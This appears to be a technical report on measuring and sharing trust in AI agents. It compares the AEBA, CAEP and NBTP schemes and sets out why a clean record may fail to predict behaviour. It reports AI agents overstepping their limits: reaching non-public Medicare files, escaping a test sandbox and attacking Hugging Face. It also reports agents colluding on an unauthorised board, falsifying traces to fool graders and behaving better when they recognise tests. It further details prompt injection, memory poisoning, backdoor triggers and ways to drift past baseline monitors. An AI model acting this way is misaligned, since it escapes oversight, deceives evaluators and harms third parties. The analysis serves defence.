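The company can keep separate counts for different ranges of payment, so that small payments don't raise the agent's trust level for large ones. The agent then starts at 0.5 for payments above, say, €100,000. If this seems too harsh, the company can count each small payment as a hundredth of a large one. The thousand small payments then count as ten large ones, the trust level is 11/12, and the expected loss is about €33,000. Under either rule, a person should check the payment. The company can also raise the agent's limit in steps, requiring enough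 checked payments at each step.

### From a trust level to a decision

NIST and Hood leave the thresholds to the organisation that relies on the agent. A company can derive its own from expected loss, which is the probability of harm multiplied by its cost.

Suppose the agent handles 60 invoices a day and a harmful run costs €4,000 on average. The company has four options:

- **Allow.** The agent works unattended.
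- **Ask.** A person confirms every payment to a new account. There is about one a day, each check costs €20, and the checks prevent 70% of the losses.
- **Restrict.** The agent prepares payments, but staff release them. This costs €2 per invoice, or €120 a day, and prevents 95% of the losses.
- **Suspend.** Staff process the invoices themselves, at €6 each or €360 a day, and the agent can do no harm.

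The total daily cost of an option is the cost of the work plus the remaining expected loss. At a 1-in-1,000 chance of harm, for example, the expected loss without checks is 60 × 0.001 × €4,000 = €240. Asking costs €20 and leaves 30% of that loss (€72), for a total of €92.

| Chance of harm per run | Allow | Ask | Restrict | Suspend | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | €24 | €27 | €121 | €360 | Allow |
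| 1 in 1,000 | €240 | €92 | €132 | €360 | Ask |
| 1 in 200 | €1,200 | €380 | €180 | €360 | Restrict |
| 1 in 20 | €12,000 | €3,620 | €720 | €360 | Suspend |

The cheapest option changes at chances of harm of about 1 in 8,400, 1 in 600 and 1 in 50. By the beta formula, a new agent would reach the "restrict" range after 48 clean test invoices, the "ask" range after about 600 clean runs and the "allow" range after about 8,400, or 140 working days. These thresholds depend on the assumed costs, and each would be ten times lower if the average loss were €40,000.

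The trust level describes a typical run, so the company still has to consider the evidence in the current one. For R-L-E-P, the 29% chance of a planted instruction means an expected loss of about €3,600 on the €12,400 payment, which justifies a €20 call to the supplier. A lower trust level raises the prior, which makes the same actions more suspicious.

An unexplained fraud can justify a stricter response than the long-run average suggests. After 3,000 clean runs and one harmful run, the formula gives a chance of harm of about 1 in 1,500, so "ask" is still the best option in the table. But until someone finds the cause, the next invoice may contain the same hidden text. Suspending the agent for one hour of an eight-hour day costs €45. Compared with letting it work unattended, this is worthwhile if the chance of another €4,000 loss in that hour exceeds about 1.1%. That chance would normally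 be 0.5%, but it could be far higher if the attacker sent the text to several suppliers' billing systems. Once staff have searched the queue and removed the affected invoices, the company can return to "ask".

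## Sharing behavioural evidence between organisations

An agent's work often crosses company boundaries, and each organisation sees only the part that passes through its own systems. In the run with the changed bank account (R-L-E-P), the company's trace contains all four steps. The bank sees only the last one, a payment of €12,400 to the account ending in 8843. The supplier has no evidence of a problem until it notices that its money has not arrived.

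Suppose agents at two other companies register the account ending in 8843 for two other suppliers in the same week. Each company sees a single change of bank, which happens in about 2% of runs according to the Markov model. Only someone who can compare the three records will notice that three unrelated suppliers seem to share an account. Shared evidence can also help a company with a new agent, because the company could use another firm's baseline until the agent has enough runs of its own.

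### Four kinds of message

An organisation can share raw events, a baseline, an alert or a change in the agent's access. The table shows what the bank could check if the company sent it one message of each kind.

| Message | In the run | What the bank can check | What it has to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw events | "10:02:11, account 2210 replaced by 8843; 10:02:14, €12,400 paid" | The signature, the order of events, and the payment against its own ledger | That the edit happened as described and nothing is missing |
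| Baseline | "In the last 90 days, 2% of runs contained a bank edit" | The signature and the period | The choice of runs and the calculation |
| Alert | "The edit has a deviation score of 0.7" | The signature | The events, the baseline and the scoring method |
| Change of access | "This agent may no longer make payments" | The signature and the sender's right to withdraw the permission | The reason, if the sender gives one |

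The bank cannot recalculate baselines and alerts without the underlying events, because they are summaries. A change of access is the company's decision, so the bank can stop accepting payments that the company no longer permits without having to agree with the company's reasons. If another firm asked the bank to block the agent, however, the bank would have to judge whether the accusation was true.

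### Events and baselines in AEBA

*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes formats for all four kinds of message. Sharif submitted the first version of this individual Internet-Draft in April. The second is dated 26 August 2026 and expires on 27 February 2027.

In this scheme, the harness sends signed events to a collector, which checks the signatures. An analyser calculates baselines and raises alerts, and a trust registry publishes revocations. One organisation may perform several of these roles. For the bank edit, the event would contain the following.

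| Field | Content for E |
|---|---|
| Protocol version | 1.0 |
| Event identifier | A random identifier |
| Agent | Copy 17 of the accounts-payable agent |
| Host runtime | The harness installation that ran the agent |
| Time | 10:02:11, as a number of seconds since the start of 1970 |
| Sequence number | 5,214 |
| Previous hash | The hash of L, the supplier lookup |
| Type and category | A tool call, in the category "tool" |
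| Payload | The tool's name, the old and new account numbers, and the outcome |

A signed envelope around the event identifies the key and the signing method. The mandatory fields do not include the clerk's request or the person the agent was working for, so the bank could not tell from the event whether anyone had asked for the edit. The harness reports model changes in separate deployment events. Sharif also requires a one-time value in every event to prevent replays, but the list of mandatory fields omits it.

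The categories leave room for interpretation. In Sharif's sample event, a payment made through a tool is categorised as "tool", while a later example counts such activity as "payment". If two companies classify such payments differently, their agents will seem to do different work even if they behave identically.

Every analyser has to keep a short-term and a long-term baseline. Sharif recommends 24 hours for the short-term baseline and 90 days for the long-term one. At 60 invoices a day, the 90-day baseline would contain about 3,900 runs and 75 bank edits. The 24-hour baseline would contain only 60 runs, and about three times in ten it would have no bank edits. A large difference between the two baselines is a warning, because an attacker may be trying to change what counts as normal.

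A minimal baseline record includes the rate of events, the mix of categories, the number of distinct tools, the cost per task, the hours of activity where relevant, and the concentration of payments among recipients. Sharif suggests measuring concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each recipient's share of payments. If the agent makes 60 payments to 60 suppliers, the index is 60 × (1/60)², or 0.017. If a criminal diverts one payment to a new account, there are still 60 recipients and the index does not change. If the criminal diverts 15 payments to that account, the index rises to 0.075.

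The other measures would barely reflect the suspicious run either. R-L-E-P has the same number of steps and tools as R-L-M-P, and the record does not describe the order of actions. The record also does not have to include the number of runs it summarises, so a receiver cannot tell a baseline of 20 runs from one of 20,000. The appendix that should define the exact form of a baseline record is still empty.

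The record also names the agent's peer groups. A peer-group statement lists the group's purpose, its members, the authority that vouches for them and the dates of validity, and is signed by that authority. This prevents an agent from falsely claiming membership of a group with a more permissive baseline. The statement need not list the model or harness each member uses, so a group may mix agents that work very differently.

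### What a deviation score of 0.7 means

The analyser gives every event a deviation score from 0 to 1 by combining four weighted components. Sharif lets each issuer choose the weights. Suppose issuer A gives the most weight to unusual tools and issuer B to unusual activity levels. The table compares their scores for the bank edit and for a harmless end-of-month rush.

| Component | Bank edit | Month-end rush | Weight, issuer A | Weight, issuer B |
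|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event rate | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Category mix | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Tool choice | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Difference from peers | 1.0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Score from issuer A | 0.70 | 0.15 | | |
| Score from issuer B | 0.18 | 0.70 | | |

A bank that held every payment with a score of 0.7 or more would stop the fraud if the company used issuer A. With issuer B, it would let the fraud through and hold the month-end payments.

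Issuers must disclose their weights to the organisations that receive the scores. The weights help only if the receiver also gets the four components, but Sharif does not specify what an alert must contain. Alerts are events in the category "custom", and each issuer invents its own type names for them.

The scale is also a problem because a score of 1 stands for the largest deviation seen during the baseline period. Suppose an issuer measures deviation in bits of surprise and the bank edit measures 5.6 bits. If nothing more surprising happened in the last 90 days, the edit scores 1.0. If the agent paid straight after a lookup during that time, which measures 10 bits, the same edit scores 0.56. An attacker who can provoke one bizarre but harmless action could therefore make later fraud look milder for up to three months. An action slightly beyond the previous record and one far beyond it also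 both score 1. Sharif requires a comparison with both baselines but does not say how to combine the results, so a receiver may not know which period a score refers to.

### Rules and revocation in AEBA

A detection rule describes a known harmful pattern. It contains an identifier, a description, a list of the agents it applies to, the pattern, a severity and a recommended action. For the suspicious run, the pattern could be "a bank edit followed by a payment to the new account, with no purchase-order match in between", and the action to hold the payment.

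Rules make up for some of the weaknesses of the baseline because they can describe the order of actions. They are also easier to check than alerts, because a company that receives this rule can test it on its own traces before using it. Under the Markov model, it would find seven or eight matches in 90 days of normal work. The sender can show how an attack works without exposing anyone's invoices. But Sharif has not yet defined a language for writing patterns, and the section he cites for the exchange format contains only a request for an official name for it.

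Once someone confirms that an agent is misbehaving, the trust registry must issue a signed revocation. It lists the agent's key, the starting time, the scope and one of four reasons: a compromised key, malicious behaviour, a policy violation or retirement. None of these describes an agent misled by hidden text, though "policy violation" comes closest.

A revocation can cover all events, future events or one type of event. A bank edit is an ordinary tool call, so revoking by type would block every tool the agent uses unless the company had given bank edits their own type. Revoking a parent agent also revokes all its descendants. Receivers may rely on a stored copy of the revocation list up to 24 hours old for critical work and up to seven days old otherwise. At 60 invoices a day, a revoked agent could make 60 more payments before a receiver with a day-old copy noticed.

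Sharif reports no evaluation of AEBA. In his worked example, an online shop's agent normally makes payments of around $40 and handles eight events a minute. After a prompt injection, it tries to pay $5,000 to a new recipient 15 times in 30 seconds, through a payment system it rarely uses. Almost any monitor would notice this, so the example gives little reason to expect AEBA to catch a single malicious payment of a normal size. Sharif also acknowledges that AEBA cannot detect a harmful agent that always stays within its baseline, such as the agent in the earlier example that copied every invoice.

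### The Shared Signals Framework

The Shared Signals Framework is a finished standard that companies can use to send each other security events, although it was designed mainly for people's accounts. When someone signs in to a service through another company's login system, the session can last for days or weeks. Before the framework, services that relied on such logins had no way to receive security updates afterwards (OpenID Foundation, 2025). The foundation, which sets standards for online identity, approved the framework and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) in September 2025, and names Apple, IBM and Okta among the adopters.

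The framework covers how to deliver events, and CAEP defines what some of them mean. A receiver subscribes to a stream of events about particular subjects, and the sender, called the transmitter, either pushes the events to the receiver or holds them for it to collect. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) explicitly includes "robotic principals" among the possible subjects, so an agent can be a subject.

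Each message is a security event token, a small signed record that names the issuer, the intended receiver, the subject and the event. In the example, the company would be the transmitter and the bank would be the receiver. The bank checks the signature and the issuer, then decides how to respond. Tulshibagwale and colleagues leave that decision to the parties, who may treat an event as background information or as an order to act.

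The event types that Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025) define in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* include several that could apply to an agent.

| Event type | Meaning | Possible use after R-L-E-P |
|---|---|---|
| Session revoked | The agent's current session is over | The bank refuses all further requests in that session |
| Token claims change | A detail in the agent's access token, the digital pass it presents with each request, has changed | The agent loses the right to pay new accounts but can still pay old ones |
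| Credential change | A password, certificate or other credential is new, different or no longer valid | The bank rejects the agent's old certificate |
| Device compliance change | A device has started or stopped meeting the company's security policy | The bank learns of a problem with the machine that runs the harness |
| Risk level change | The subject's risk is now low, medium or high | The bank asks a person to confirm each payment |

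The risk level is the closest equivalent to a behavioural trust signal, but the event contains no evidence for it. The sender should give a reason but can word it freely. In one of Cappalli and Tulshibagwale's examples, a user's risk falls from high to low, and the stated reason is that the user's password was found in a data breach. The example is probably a mistake, but a receiver could not tell from the event whether the level or the reason was wrong.

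A receiver may also be unable to process risk levels at all. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) is a draft that sets out minimum features to let products from different vendors work together. It covers revoked sessions, credential changes and device compliance, but not risk levels. A product has to support only one of the three, so two compliant products may have no event type in common. The working group decided on 15 September to revise the draft and restart the review (OpenID Foundation, *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026).

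People disagree about whether agents need new standards. Cerbos' *AuthZEN, Shared Signals, SCIM Events, IPSIE* describes a panel at which one speaker considered existing login standards too constrained for agents that choose services as they go. Tulshibagwale answered that companies change their systems gradually, so anything new has to build on what they already have. The framework allows such additions, because senders may add fields to an event and receivers must ignore fields they do not understand. A company could therefore attach the identifiers of E and P to a "high risk" event. A bank that understood them could request the two records, while any other bank would still receive the warning.

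### Outside measurers in NBTP

In both schemes described so far, a company can be the source of the evidence about its own agent. In *NirvanAI Behavioral Trust Protocol (NBTP)*, Pelto (2026) instead assigns the measurement to independent services, which he calls oracle scanners. These examine text from an agent's work and sign the results. They must not belong to the company that runs the agent, and they must publish their methods. Each receiver then calculates its own trust score for the agent from the signed results.

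Each result gives scores from 0 to 1 for incoherence, hallucination (made-up content) and what Pelto calls "alignment friction". The trust score also runs from 0 to 1. An agent at 0.7 or above can count as trusted after completing a probation period, one between 0.4 and 0.7 is suspect, and one below 0.4 is quarantined. An agent with fewer than three outside measurers cannot score above 0.6.

Trust scores fall quickly without new measurements. At the default rate, the score is multiplied by e^(−0.001*t*) after *t* seconds, so even a perfect score falls below 0.7 in six minutes and below 0.4 in about 15. An accounts-payable agent that stopped work at 6:00 pm would be in quarantine by about 6:15. To get out, it would have to pass the entry test again and restart at 0.5, or 0.65 if a verified person backed it. Networks can choose a slower rate, but even the slowest one allowed would put an idle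 agent in quarantine within about two and a half hours.

Outside measurement also leaves the agent with a good deal of control. The agent submits the text for examination, so it could submit its polite emails to suppliers and leave out the bank edit. It also distributes the signed results, so if five services examined it, it could pass on the three best results and withhold the other two. Pelto penalises agents that stop supplying results and requires a small computation for each request to discourage meaningless submissions. Neither measure prevents an agent from selecting genuine but flattering samples.

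The NBTP draft expired on 6 October 2026, and no later version seems to have appeared. Pelto submitted it as an individual, and no IETF group adopted it. A disclosure filed with the IETF (2026) on the day of submission lists his company, NirvanAI, as the holder of or applicant for a related patent, which might have discouraged others from building on the draft.

### Comparing scores

A bank that deals with many companies could receive scores from several of these schemes.

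| Scheme | Scale | High values mean |
|---|---|---|
| AEBA | 0 to 1 | Far from the baseline |
| Hood's trust score | 0 to 1 | Trustworthy |
| NBTP trust score | 0 to 1 | Trustworthy, if measured recently |
| CAEP risk level | Low, medium, high | Risky |

A value of 0.7 is a warning in AEBA but favourable in the other two numerical schemes. Scales may differ even between schemes by the same author. Sharif (2026) defines five trust levels, from L0 to L4, in *ATTP*, a protocol for communication between agents and servers. Converting all the scores to a scale from 0 to 100 would make them look comparable, but they still would not be.

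Issuers could more usefully report how often harmful and harmless runs reach a given score. Suppose 90% of harmful runs and 1% of harmless ones score at least 0.7 with issuer A, while the figures for issuer B are 40% and 8%. An alert at this threshold multiplies the odds of harm by 90 if it comes from A and by 5 if it comes from B. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, the chance of harm is about 8% after an alert from A and 0.5% after one from B. The bank can then treat the two alerts differently even if both have a score of 0.7.

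Both issuers could obtain such figures by scoring the same set of recorded runs, including some with planted instructions. The results would still depend on how closely those runs resembled each company's real work.

### Privacy

Traces can reveal a lot about people who never agreed to have their data shared. Sharif says events may contain customers' identities, payment recipients, document contents and login details. He requires companies to limit personal data, encrypt what they store and delete it on time. Baselines can be sensitive too, because a competitor could learn from the concentration of payments that a company depends on two or three suppliers.

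Several of these protections make the evidence less useful. Sharif prefers hashed identifiers wherever a receiver only needs to match records. With these, the three companies in the opening example could discover that they had all registered the same account without any of them revealing the account number. But hashes that resist guessing need a secret value, and the companies can compare their hashes only if they all use the same one. They therefore have to trust each other or an intermediary.

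Sharing only part of a trace also makes it harder to check for gaps. Suppose the company sends the bank only its payment events, and two of them have sequence numbers 5,220 and 5,232. The bank learns that the agent took 11 steps in between, but not whether one of them was a bank edit. It also cannot follow the hash chain across the gap. The company may have left out those events to hide a fraud or to protect other suppliers' data.

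Deletion has a similar effect. Sharif accepts that erasing personal data may partly break the signed chain. His companion draft on audit trails, also submitted to the IETF, uses tombstones to mark where deleted entries used to be. These let an auditor tell a declared deletion from a missing record, but they do not restore the evidence.

Sending data to more organisations increases the risk of a leak. In NBTP, every measurer reads the text it examines. Pelto forbids measurers to share that text or keep it longer than necessary, though an agent's owner has no obvious way to verify that they comply. Tulshibagwale and colleagues recommend separate event tokens for unrelated receivers, so that none of them learns who else is following the same subject. Senders must also get a user's consent before sharing personal data the user has not already agreed to release.

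### False accusations

A false alert does more damage once a company shares it, because other firms may refuse to deal with an agent that has done nothing wrong. In the earlier base-rate example, only 9 of 109 alerts were true. A company that forwarded all 109 to ten business partners would send 1,000 false alerts.

A weak accusation can look strong when several firms repeat it. In the same example, a second alert raised the chance of harm from 8% to 89%, but that alert was independent of the first. When firms share alerts, the second may only repeat the first. Tulshibagwale and colleagues provide a field that a transmitter can use to mark several events as having the same cause. This prevents double counting within one transmitter's messages, but a second firm that repeats the claim may put a new value in that field. Each firm should therefore say whether it saw the behaviour itself or heard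 about it from someone else.

The proposals offer little protection to agents accused of misbehaviour. AEBA contains no procedure for appeals or for reinstating a revoked agent, and Sharif does not say who must confirm the misbehaviour. Since a revocation extends to all descendants, a mistake about one parent agent could stop 60 sub-agents. In CAEP, a sender can give separate explanations to administrators and users and can later lower the risk level, but it does not have to hear from the accused. Pelto offers the most protection. If nobody has validated the baseline behind a score, the issuer must disclose this, and the score may not be the only reason to revoke an agent or refuse it service.

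An agent's owner can contest an accusation only if they know which runs it concerns and can see the relevant events. The owner also needs someone other than the accuser to decide the case, particularly if the accuser is a competitor. In the R-L-E-P case, a call to the supplier might settle the matter in minutes. Any correction then has to reach every organisation that received the accusation, so the sender must keep a list of them. Until the case is decided, the bank could hold only payments to the new account, which would limit the damage if the accusation is false.

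### Claims about one's own agent

A company that wants others to accept its agent has a reason to present the agent's behaviour favourably. It can choose which runs enter the baseline, set the weights, or classify a serious incident as a test. In AEBA, the harness may also forward events that the agent has signed itself. *AEBA*, a promotional article for the framework, presents having the agent's own process observe its behaviour and sign the output as an advantage, but the agent could falsify its record.

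A receiver can allow for this by asking how likely the same report would be if the agent were unsafe. Suppose 95% of companies with safe agents would report low deviation scores, but so would 80% of those with unsafe ones. A report of low scores then multiplies the odds that the agent is safe by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. If the bank initially thought the agent was 90% likely to be safe, its estimate rises to about 91%.

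Unfavourable reports deserve more weight because they go against the sender's interests. Suppose 30% of companies with unsafe agents would report a high risk, compared with 1% of those with safe ones. Such a report multiplies the odds that the agent is unsafe by 30, so the bank's estimate of the chance that it is safe falls from 90% to 23%. If the bank automatically penalised every admission, companies would be less willing to report problems. To encourage honest warnings, it might respond to an early one by checking payments to new accounts rather than blocking the agent.

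The bank can also compare the company's claims with its own list of payments, but it has no record of the edit to the bank details because that was made inside the company's systems. To check the edit, the bank would have to ask the supplier.

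## When a good record does not predict good behaviour

A company with a signed record of 3,000 clean invoice runs still has to decide whether to check the next one. To rely on the agent because of its record, the company needs five premises:

1. The record is complete, so any harm the agent did shows up in it.
2. Future tasks resemble past ones.
3. The agent has not changed.
4. The agent behaves the same whether or not it thinks someone is observing it.
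5. Agents fail independently, so one copy's failure does not make another's more likely.

If all five premises hold, the agent will probably handle the next invoice as it handled the others, but if one is false, even an accurate record can be a poor guide. Two incidents at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 cast doubt on several of these premises.

### Harm that nobody has noticed yet

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was running on an experimental internal model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's products. Its task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, according to the company's description quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). It was supposed to use published statistics, but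 OpenAI says it also retrieved internal files, though no individual patient records.

Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, 54 days after it happened. Australian government systems missed it too, and in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says the investigation will also examine why. On 10 September, OpenAI notified the agency that runs the portal through an email address for tip-offs from the public.

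OpenAI had records of the agent's activity all along, but had not judged what the agent had done. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the company found the access in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A company has the same gap in its record if it counts a run as clean because nobody has complained. Suppose harm in invoice runs also takes 54 days to come to light. At 60 invoices per working day, the latest 2,300 or so runs are too recent to count. Only about 700 of the 3,000 clean runs remain, so the harm rate could be as high as 0.4% instead of 0.1%.

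Reading the trace may not show whether an agent's access was permitted. OpenAI's agents also queried a reporting system of the Victorian health department, and the company says it is unclear how much of that information should have been accessible, because this depends on the department's policies. First accounts of an incident can also be wrong. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials on the Medicare portal, but its later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

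A company can do much to make its record more complete. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected contact with the internet. Infobae reports that he credited this monitoring with allowing OpenAI to notify the government of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. Australia also plans to make AI companies report immediately when a model acts out of control, though its announcement did not define the term. Faster alarms shorten the delay only for the kinds of harm they detect. An alarm for unexpected internet traffic would not detect the bank edit in R-L-E-P, which the agent made inside the company's own systems.

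### Impossible tasks and hidden triggers

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Each agent had to show it could exploit a software flaw. OpenAI's technical report states that no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that some of these may be impossible. The agents set up an unauthorised message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on it were among the 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The agents' record on solvable tasks would have been a poor guide to what they did when they got stuck.

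If the purchase-order system worked during all 3,000 of an invoice agent's runs, the record contains no evidence about what the agent does during an outage.

A harder case is a hidden trigger, a particular input that sets off harmful behaviour someone has built into the model, for instance through its training data. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) classifies 116 papers by the part of the agent under threat and by how long the threat takes to appear, and it places threats that depend on a trigger in the slowest class. Until the trigger appears, an agent with one can behave exactly like an agent without one, so a clean record is equally likely from both.

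Suppose a phrase that triggers bad behaviour occurs in one invoice out of 10,000. An agent with this trigger has a 74% chance (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰) of processing 3,000 invoices without meeting the phrase. A clean record over those invoices therefore reduces the odds that the agent has such a trigger by only about a quarter. If an attacker saves the phrase for a single large invoice, the record doesn't reduce the odds at all.

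Chu's survey of work up to April 2026 concludes that no benchmark covers threats that depend on a trigger or build up across sessions. The claim about triggers seems too strong, because the survey includes a benchmark of eight ways to plant a backdoor in a model. Chu also classified all the papers without a second person checking the categories.

The best way to deal with unfamiliar tasks is to test the agent on them first. The company can give it test invoices that involve an outage, two suppliers with nearly the same name, or an unusually large amount. This works for differences that someone thinks of, but it is close to useless against a well-chosen trigger for bad behaviour. If the trigger is one particular six-digit supplier number, 300 test invoices with different numbers cover 0.03% of the possibilities.

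### Slow change and a moving baseline

An agent with a memory can change while its model and harness stay the same, so the change doesn't show in the version number as a model update does. Chu describes how a document from a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later, with no detectable anomaly at either point. An invoice agent might read a forged message and store the note "supplier 212 confirms new accounts by email". It would then skip the phone call for that supplier, and each run would look like ordinary work by an agent following its notes. In one experiment that Chu cites, attackers who could only send the agent queries planted false memories 98.2% of the time.

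Slow change is especially hard to detect when the baseline updates itself. The earlier monitor starts from a 4% rate of bank edits and allows five percentage points above the baseline. Suppose it now resets the baseline every week to nine-tenths of the old one plus one-tenth of that week's rate.

If an attacker raises the rate by *r* points a week, this adds *r* points to the gap between rate and baseline each week, while the update removes a tenth of the gap. The gap therefore levels off at 10*r*. At half a point a week, it approaches five points but never exceeds that level, so the monitor never raises an alert. After a year, 30% of runs contain a bank edit, and the baseline has risen to about 25%.

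A fixed reference of 4% solves this particular problem, because the rate passes 9% in week 11. Someone then has to find out whether the change is legitimate, which is the right question but takes time to answer.

A fixed reference does not help if the company measures the wrong thing. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant during training, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. A monitor that counted all unauthorised messages would have shown almost no change. In accounts payable, the share of runs with a bank edit could likewise stay at 4% while more of the edits became fraudulent. The company has to call some of the suppliers to check the edits and detect this.

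### Agents that expect someone to check

If an agent behaves well only when it expects someone to check, its record will be best in the runs that the company examines most closely. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents in the Hugging Face incident thought that the test's automatic scorer would read their traces to check whether they had solved the task in the intended way, so they put a great deal of work into making the traces look legitimate. METR, which tests AI models, understands that OpenAI had built no such check.

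Some attempts to falsify traces partly succeeded. METR found that about 7% of the traces it evaluated were falsified in places, though all the cases it saw were small in scale. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two findings may refer to different sets of logs. Either way, the attempts show that agents can try to control what a trace shows.

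An agent can also change its behaviour when it recognises a test, so good behaviour in tests is evidence about its unobserved behaviour only to the extent that it cannot tell whether it is being tested.

The earlier limit of 1% was for an agent that ignored the hidden instructions in 300 test invoices, and it assumes that the agent can't recognise tests. If the agent recognises 80% of them and always behaves well when it does, the limit rises to about 5%. If it recognises 95%, the limit is 20%, and at 99% the result rules out almost nothing. The company doesn't know which limit applies unless it has separately measured how often the agent recognises tests.

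Tests can also make an agent look worse than it is. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models attacked infrastructure outside their task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the harness and instructions of its products instead of the sparse instructions used in tests. Much of the difference between test and deployment behaviour may therefore not be due to pretence. However, OpenAI measured both rates in an evaluation, so the models may have behaved better because the product's instructions made them expect more scrutiny.

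The most reassuring evidence comes from the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI found that the models described their attempts at deception very openly there, so anyone reading it would have noticed. The attempts were aimed at automatic graders, and OpenAI found little sign of efforts to mislead human reviewers. This openness may not last, since GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is already less revealing.

### Seven hundred agents at once

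On 8 July, OpenAI started experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. By 13 July, about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the unauthorised board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. These numbers are approximate because METR based them on six days of work at OpenAI, much of it done with AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

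If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of joining an attack, one or two would have joined. But the agents had much in common, including a shared software service and tasks that were impossible by mistake. They also recruited each other, and OpenAI names messages between agents as one of the causes. METR traced the assignments of nine agents in a random sample of 30 to a single coordinating agent. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part alongside agents running on the internal research model, so identical models were not necessary.

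#### Why a peer group stops working

Suppose a monitor counts how often each agent contacts outside systems. All ordinary agents have the same low count, and all deviating agents have the same high one. If a share *f* of the peer group deviates, each deviating agent lies √((1 − *f*)/*f*) standard deviations above the group's mean, and each ordinary agent lies √(*f*/(1 − *f*)) below it. These distances don't depend on the size of the gap between the two counts, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the gap.

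| Share of peers that deviate | Deviating agent, above the mean | Ordinary agent, below the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 25% | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 58% (700 of 1,200) | 0.8 | 1.2 |

If a monitor flags only agents more than three standard deviations from the group mean, it flags none once a tenth of the group deviates. When 58% deviate, the ordinary agents look more anomalous than the attackers.

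How much the attackers stand out depends heavily on which agents they are compared with. Among 20,000 agents, 700 attackers would be 3.5% of the group and more than five standard deviations above the mean. But a careful analyst might well have compared agents with similar tasks, and those with impossible tasks were the most likely to deviate.

#### Who noticed what

Signals existed well before the attack. The table follows OpenAI's own account.

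| Date in 2026 | Signal | Who noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent uses a message board, and agents reach the internet against the rules | An internal team | In early July, the leaders of incident response were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | Agents probe the internal network | A security tool, then responders, who trace it to the test and find the board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
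| 5 July | A shared service has failed under the agents' activity | Monitoring systems, then responders | OpenAI finds that agents had taken control of the service, closes the gaps it knows of and resumes cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | Hugging Face | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity in OpenAI's systems | A security tool | On 20 July, investigators connect OpenAI's agents with the attack, and the company stops the test |

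The attack of 11 to 13 July did not lead OpenAI to its own agents, and the alert of 19 July concerned separate activity against OpenAI's infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reads the company's report as showing that it missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The entry for 27 June supports Axios' reading, because by then responders had found the board and linked it to the test. Better detection would not have helped much if the people who received the alert still let the test continue.

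Some signals become stronger when many agents fail together, which is the best answer to the problem with peer groups. The outage of early July happened because so many agents were active at once. A rule that isolated agents must not exchange messages also needs no peer group, since the first message breaks it. OpenAI ran the automatic reviewer from its coding product on traces from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each trace. The reviewer judges an action regardless of how many other agents are doing the same. The test was preliminary and used traces already known to be harmful, so it did not measure how many false alarms the reviewer would raise.

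### Tests and other evidence

A company can test each premise to some extent, though never completely.

| Premise | Test | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The record is complete | Compare traces with the bank's statements, and review a random sample of old runs that nobody flagged | Harm that leaves no sign in either record |
| Tasks are similar | Compare new invoices with past ones by amount, supplier and working conditions, and fill the gaps with test invoices | Triggers that nobody has thought of |
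| The agent has not changed | Run the same saved invoices every week with the agent's current memory, and compare the results with a fixed reference | Changes that those invoices do not bring out |
| Observation makes no difference | Mix test invoices with real ones, and vary at random whether the agent is told about monitoring | Whether it recognises the tests anyway |
| Failures are independent | Give many copies the same hostile invoice and count how many fail | Agents influencing each other in ways the test does not allow |

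Other evidence depends less on the agent's record, and the most direct is a limit on what the agent can do. An agent with no way to release payments cannot divert one, whether it is new, changed, triggered or unobserved.

Limits should allow for copies of an agent failing together. Suppose 100 copies each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. The average is one failure a day whether or not the failures are linked. If the copies fail independently, five or more fail on about one day in 290. If they always fail together, all 100 fail on one day in 100. On that day, a limit of €5,000 on each copy's payments to new accounts allows a total loss of €500,000, while a shared daily limit caps the total at €50,000 however many copies fail.

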